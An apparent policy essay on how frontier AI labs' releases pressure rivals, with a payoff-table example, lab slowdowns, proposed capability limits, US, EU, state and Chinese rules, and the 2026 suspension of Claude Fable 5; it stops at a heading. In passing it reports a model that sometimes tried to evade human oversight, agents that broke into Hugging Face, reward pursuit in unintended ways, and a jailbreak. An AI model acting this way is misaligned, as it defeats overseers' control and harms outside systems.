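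A Semafor column published a week after Kimi K3's launch argued that it would be futile to enforce the ban on Chinese open-weight models that some had called for. Like Toner, it recommended preparing for the spread of powerful models instead. The column is right about models that are already public, since nobody can find and delete every copy. A national ban also wouldn't bind developers abroad, although China has drafted export controls of its own.

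Restrictions are more practical before a model is published, because only a few companies can train an AGI-class model and a government can supervise them much more easily than it can police everyone with a copy. But because training keeps getting cheaper, restrictions on publishing will mainly delay widespread access, so preparing for it is necessary with or without a ban.

Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks that by the time a dangerous open model appeared, governments and companies would have much stronger closed models that could find and stop a terrorist group using it. The February essay objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who run open models, which no country could impose alone. It also argues that closed models are not far enough ahead. This is most clearly true in biology, where few defences can be ready within a lead of several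 months. Withholding weights is therefore most worthwhile for models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

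## How one company's release affects its competitors

A company that withholds a dangerous model gives up sales and may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one. Each company's release therefore changes what its competitors would gain or lose by waiting.

### How a release puts pressure on rivals

The most direct pressure is commercial. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can use a better model to win over customers, investors and researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

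A release also shows that a capability is achievable, which makes it easier for rivals to justify spending on it. Even a restricted release can have this effect. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but published its results, and by late June OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

Each release can also reduce the risk added by the next one, since attackers may already have a model nearly as good. Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI announced with its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Anthropic included a similar footnote in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that if a rival passed a danger threshold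 without adequate safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards."

Both clauses came with conditions. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41% and still meet it. The only limit on such a reduction would be OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

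AGI-class models can also speed up rivals' research, because engineers with access can use them to write code and run experiments. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Rivals who can buy access to a model may get some of the same benefit, on top of any gains from distillation.

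A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to speed up its own research. If the model doubled the pace of that research, the developer could make six months' progress in three months. A company that keeps a model internal may therefore lose sales but extend its technical lead, and rivals who suspect this have a reason to hurry too.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model and can either release it now or wait three months to improve its safeguards. The following numbers are invented:

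- If both companies release at the same time, now or later, each earns $5 billion.
- If only one releases now, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion.
- Each early release costs both companies $2 billion, because the resulting incidents damage trust in the whole industry.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets $5 billion, B gets $5 billion | A gets nothing, B gets $6 billion |
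| **A releases now** | A gets $6 billion, B gets nothing | A gets $1 billion, B gets $1 billion |

If company B waits, company A gets $6 billion by releasing now and $5 billion by waiting. If B releases, A gets $1 billion by releasing and nothing by waiting. A is $1 billion better off releasing in either case, and so is B. If both release, they get $1 billion each, but they would have got $5 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger. The table doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

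A promise to wait would not be enough by itself, because each company would still gain $1 billion by breaking it. A shared rule works if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than $1 billion. Better inspection therefore reduces the penalty needed. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion if inspectors caught one in ten violations, but only $2 billion if they caught half.

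Liability can have the same effect. If a company expected to pay $3 billion for harm to the public after releasing early, it would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. But victims would have to show which model had helped their attacker, which is often difficult. If they succeeded only one time in ten, the expected payment would fall to $300 million and both companies would release early.

Customers could also lead both companies to wait, without a court or government stepping in. Suppose customers worth $1.5 billion leave a company that releases early and go to one that waits. Releasing alone then brings in $4.5 billion, less than the $5 billion from waiting. If the other company has already released, waiting brings in $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion from releasing too. Both companies therefore wait, but only if customers can tell which company is more careful.

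The incentive to release grows with the advantage of being first. If releasing alone earned $12 billion in sales instead of $8 billion, the expected penalty needed to keep both companies waiting would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a more general model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger prize for the winner also makes agreement harder. In some versions, both sides would prefer to pause, and the only obstacle is each side's fear that the other won't. Reliable information about the rival could then be enough to get both to pause without any penalty.

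Companies choose whether to release a model or wait every few months, so one that waits now can retaliate later if its rival releases. Repeating the choice makes cooperation easier, unless a company believes that the first to build a self-improving AI will win permanently.

### What companies released after Mythos Preview

| 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted |
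| 9 June | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Public, but offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| June | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Open weights |
| 7 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Public, after a restricted preview |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 | Public |
| 17 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Public, with the weights promised by 27 July |
| 14 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Public, with the weights about two weeks later |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then subscribers |
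| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Public |
| 23 October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public, with the weights about two weeks later |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Public |
| 10 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Public, after a restricted release |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Public |

The launches of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 a day apart could have explanations other than a race. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because of government concerns about national security, and launched it once the Trump administration approved. SpaceXAI could not have built Grok 4.5 in a day, so at most it changed the date of its announcement. The timing could also be a coincidence, since companies release so many models. If the 13 releases in the table had fallen at random over the 225 days, on average one pair would have landed on the same day or on consecutive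 days, compared with the two pairs that did.

GPT-6 Astra may be a case of a company cutting its safety work short because of a rival, which would be better evidence of competitive pressure. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged when it released Astra that the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight, and 80,000 Hours says outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. But OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks and accepted a 20% increase in computing for new safety monitoring. Competition may have shortened the delay, but evidently did not prevent it.

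A company that delays a release for safety can lose some of its lead over competitors. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back for four months for safety. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During those months OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which did as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack but was much worse at developing exploits.

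Open-weight models also put pressure on companies to release their best models, because a company that withholds its best model has to compete using an older one. Krywko reports that Kimi K3 generally scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lower than Fable 5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks. If the June export controls had kept Fable offline through July, Anthropic would have been charging for Opus 4.8 while Moonshot prepared to give away a model that was better by those benchmarks.

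Moonshot has good commercial reasons to publish its models' weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that doing so lets a company short of chips use the computing capacity of everyone who hosts its model. US controls on chip exports slow Chinese developers, but by making chips scarce they also encourage the kind of release that puts the most pressure on American companies' prices.

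### Anthropic's delay

The strongest evidence that companies can resist these pressures came in the autumn. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted users. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken several steps to slow down:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.
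- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable.

Some news reports merged the first two steps. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the six weeks applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. The pause on releases had no fixed end date.

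Amodei wanted the six-week delay to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights.

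Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei wrote, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would halve a three-month lead. But the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because the company is continuing smaller-scale research and can apply the results in January. Its staff can also use new models for safety work during the 14-day wait. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which suggests that he considers 14 days only a start.

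Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can verify when training begins. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, so the news was five weeks old. The newsletter concedes that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the prospectus is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. Its stronger point is that Anthropic kept releasing products, launching Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

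Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, WPXI reported, though some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. If investors do reward caution, a delay hurts a company less than assumed in the payoff table.

### Whether one company's example can move the others

Anthropic's strategy depends on what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as the main example. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers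 and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the two-company example, this is equivalent to customers rewarding caution, except that the more careful company can gain good engineers as well as customers.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the best available safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains in safety don't justify the faster race to superintelligence.

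The best recent evidence for Amodei's theory concerns independent evaluators. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei's theory predicts this kind of matching. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

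Anthropic's example is harder to credit for rivals' delays. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published three days before Amodei's first essay, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned that no laboratory could responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer". The same incidents frightened both companies, so each might have slowed down without the other's example.

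Showing that Anthropic's example works would require a rival to follow it in adopting a practice that puts the rival at a disadvantage, without a law or an incident of its own to explain the change. Google waiting before it uses a new model for research would be a good test, particularly if outsiders could check the dates. The evidence would be stronger if the rival kept to the practice when it was falling behind. If rivals use Anthropic's six-week delay to take its customers and change nothing else, that will confirm the payoff table. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Google released them before Amodei's announcement, so they can't have been a response to it.

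Amodei does not expect example to be enough, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

### Attempts to agree on limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests a series of capability thresholds, each of which a company could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. Its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This is the problem in the two-company example, which OpenAI proposes to solve with a shared rule.

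OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that each company adopt common limits individually.

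Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

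| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies could also respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways its developer did not intend. Kaplan would add tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before internal use. OpenAI had proposed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", so the two companies disagree less than their dispute over the limit suggests.

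Neither proposal yet has what made the shared rule work in the example. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Compliance would also be difficult to check. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could tell the difference, so the promise of full access for evaluators matters more than the choice of measure.

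Companies that coordinate may also break competition law. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

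The subscribers' complaint has some economic logic, since customers wait longer for a better product if every company delays. US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back products, but not from independently deciding to do so. Pachocki's suggestion that companies adopt limits individually is therefore legally safer than a joint commitment. But it is also less effective, because a company in the position of A or B needs assurance that its rival will wait too, and the firmer that assurance is, the more it resembles an agreement.

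## What governments can do before and after a release

Governments can supply the enforcement that companies' own agreements lack, but their options narrow as a model spreads. Stopping a model before release affects few people outside the company. After release, a shutdown could take away something that millions of people use every day. Once the weights are public, a government order can no longer stop people from using the model.

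### Before release: testing by agreement

The US government tests unreleased AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis, so an administration could close it or redirect its work. The centre is also exposed to political pressure. One director, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, and White House officials had reportedly been worried about the director's ties to Anthropic.

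President Trump added a second voluntary process with an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies, on 2 June. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

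1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are above it.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

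Developers can decline to take part at any step. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

The order's 30 days of government access come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners." Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. If that stage also lasted 30 days, a developer that used the whole process would release its model to the public after 60 days. Lawyers at the firm Skadden read the order the same way in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Taft's summary instead opens by describing a review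 before companies release models to the public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) puts the 30 days before "a broad release".

The order's tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI assesses biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but those results don't affect which models the order covers.

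### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. They presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies there agreed to it. The administration was still keeping it secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

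Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a version of the model that is as close to launch-ready as possible. Several officials share responsibility for the review, and no single agency is in charge.

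During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. If developers follow this rule, it will be an unusual case of a government restricting internal deployment. The restriction could also hurt developers more than the delay in sales, because they use new models to speed up their research. A full 30 days would be more than twice as long as the experimental wait that Anthropic adopted in November.

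Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That spares their developers a review, but it also exempts the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will choose closed models because those seem to have the government's approval. Developers of open models are not sure whether they could volunteer for review.

People with different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to give the job to a civilian agency. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a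 developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or to who makes the decision.

On 29 September the administration and six companies signed a further voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed dates for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

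These controls apply before release and to models a company never releases, which the June order mostly does not cover. An auditor could also check whether a company had kept a promise to wait. But the company hires the auditor. The accord also created no legal requirements, so a company that missed a date would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

### At release: the restriction of GPT-5.6

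That displeasure had already affected a release in June. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer individually and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

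OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder. OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. But it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

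The request went further than OpenAI's policy required. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the code behind Chrome and Firefox, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical level. The government may have had its own evidence, or it may have given more weight to the uncertainty OpenAI acknowledged about its benchmarks.

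The administration approved a broad launch in early July, less than two weeks after the preview began. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made government approval of public releases a formal practice. It says the process was "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion on the day of the preview, calling the order a de facto involuntary preapproval system.

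OpenAI gave up sales to comply with a government request that it publicly opposed. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company hoping to sell to the government has other reasons to cooperate. The request achieved about as much as a formal power to refuse permission could have, but a company refused a licence can usually see the rule and appeal.

In September the government also reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6, and Greg Brockman told reporters that officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web pointed out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because OpenAI did not need the government's approval. That was formally true, but after June OpenAI had good reason to think that an objection would have consequences.

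### Duties under European and state law

Europe, California and New York have statutes that bind companies regardless of their relations with the White House. Depending on the statute, a duty may begin when a company develops a model, uses it internally or releases it. A duty tied only to release gives a company a reason to keep its best model to itself.

| Law | Development and internal use | Release | After release |
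|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; assessment and reduction of serious risks | Report serious incidents; answer the Commission's demands |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a transparency report | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
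| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Publish a transparency report | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or knowing that it will, even if release is months away. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. These duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that used a model only for its own research could avoid most of these duties. Open-weight developers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

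Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are inadequate or its scientific panel raises an alarm. To do so, it can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. As The Next Web noted, these powers begin once a model is on the market, so the Commission, like Washington, did not clear GPT-6 Astra in advance.

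California's SB 53 does more to regulate internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety frameworks must explain how they review risks before deploying a model to others or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the law does not let California stop a release, and training has become efficient enough that a company can build a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

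New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that amendments drop the prohibition and bring the law close to California's. New York's law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The federal government could still challenge such laws. Also in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to litigate over state AI regulation.

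The penalties vary much more than the duties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. In the earlier two-company example, each company gained $1 billion by releasing early, so neither a Californian fine nor the European maximum would be enough to change its decision. The Commission's power to bar a model from the European market is the bigger deterrent, because the company could lose all of the model's sales there.

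### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply regardless of who releases the technology. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), by AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

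The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is realistic, since requiring a licence would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers that already hold it. If officials apply the licensing to publication, even a simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to object before a new model's weights are released. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

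In June, the US government cut foreigners off from hosted models. China's draft would do nearly the opposite, leaving hosted access alone and regulating the movement of the technology itself. China's approach is better for controlling misuse, because a developer keeps control of a hosted model but not of an exported copy. But a simplified licence could become a formality, especially while publishing weights helps Chinese companies win users abroad.

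### After a hosted release: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could share Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it cut off everyone. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), officials had reportedly asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had refused.

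The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials can issue one quickly because it needs no public notice and, unlike a decision on a licence application, no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in this letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation that lets the department impose licence requirements by informing a company.

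It is doubtful that either ground covers a hosted model. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Export control specialists quoted by the Miami Herald went further, saying the regulations do not control remote access. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the action seemed to be a significant new use of these powers, with consequences for the wider AI industry (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department withdrew the order before a court had to decide, so the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

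Anthropic also disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

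Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later defended the decision, saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. But CAISI may have reached that view only after the directive, and Anthropic was summarising CAISI's view in its own favour. Outsiders could have judged the department's evaluation for themselves if it had been published.

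### The conditions for restoring access

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The settlement included a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Lutnick's letter also reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on later releases and tell it about malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

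Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, lend staff and computing power to government research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Most of these commitments are sensible, and some continued earlier work. But it was much harder for Anthropic to refuse while its best products were offline, and the commitments don't bind any other company.

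Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking." He noted that the bureau that stopped Fable was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Those sales may improve a rival's hacking ability more than a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match.

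The Center for American Progress was more worried about abuse. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. With secret rules, a president could favour one company over another, or give one party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the opposition. Yet the Center accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

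Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who may use this power, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. An emergency power could still let the government issue an order on a Friday evening, as long as it had to show its evidence to a judge within days. Under the June procedure, Anthropic was offline for 18 days and had to negotiate to get back online.

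### The cost of stopping everyone

The suspension showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. It also cut off every legitimate user among what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. In the earlier worked example, a public release with 100 million users caused $10 million of expected harm a year, or about $490,000 over 18 days. An 18-day suspension that prevented all of this harm would be worth about half a cent per user, which is less than almost anyone would lose by going without the model.

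If users lost an average of one dollar each, the expected harm would have to be about $2 billion a year to justify the suspension. In the example, expected harm reaches $5 billion a year if one user in 10,000 intends serious harm and the safeguards fail every time. Officials who believed that Fable's safeguards were about to collapse could therefore reasonably have wanted it offline, while Anthropic, which thought the safeguards had barely weakened, could reasonably have considered the order absurd. The suspension also prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another model.

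A narrower order would have caused much less disruption. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, and it could have tried blocking cybersecurity questions just as broadly while officials investigated. Security staff and some programmers would have lost help, but translators and accountants would not have been affected. Officials might have objected that they no longer trusted the classifier that would do the blocking. A narrower order would still have been a reasonable first step, given that nobody had demonstrated a dangerous result.

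An order based on nationality is a particularly poor way to prevent misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable while a nurse in Toronto lost access. The department drew this distinction because it had no statute made for dangerous models and relied on export law, which regulates transfers to foreigners. If companies build nationality checks to prepare for the next order, a future suspension would affect only customers abroad, not Americans.

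### Allied testers and Washington

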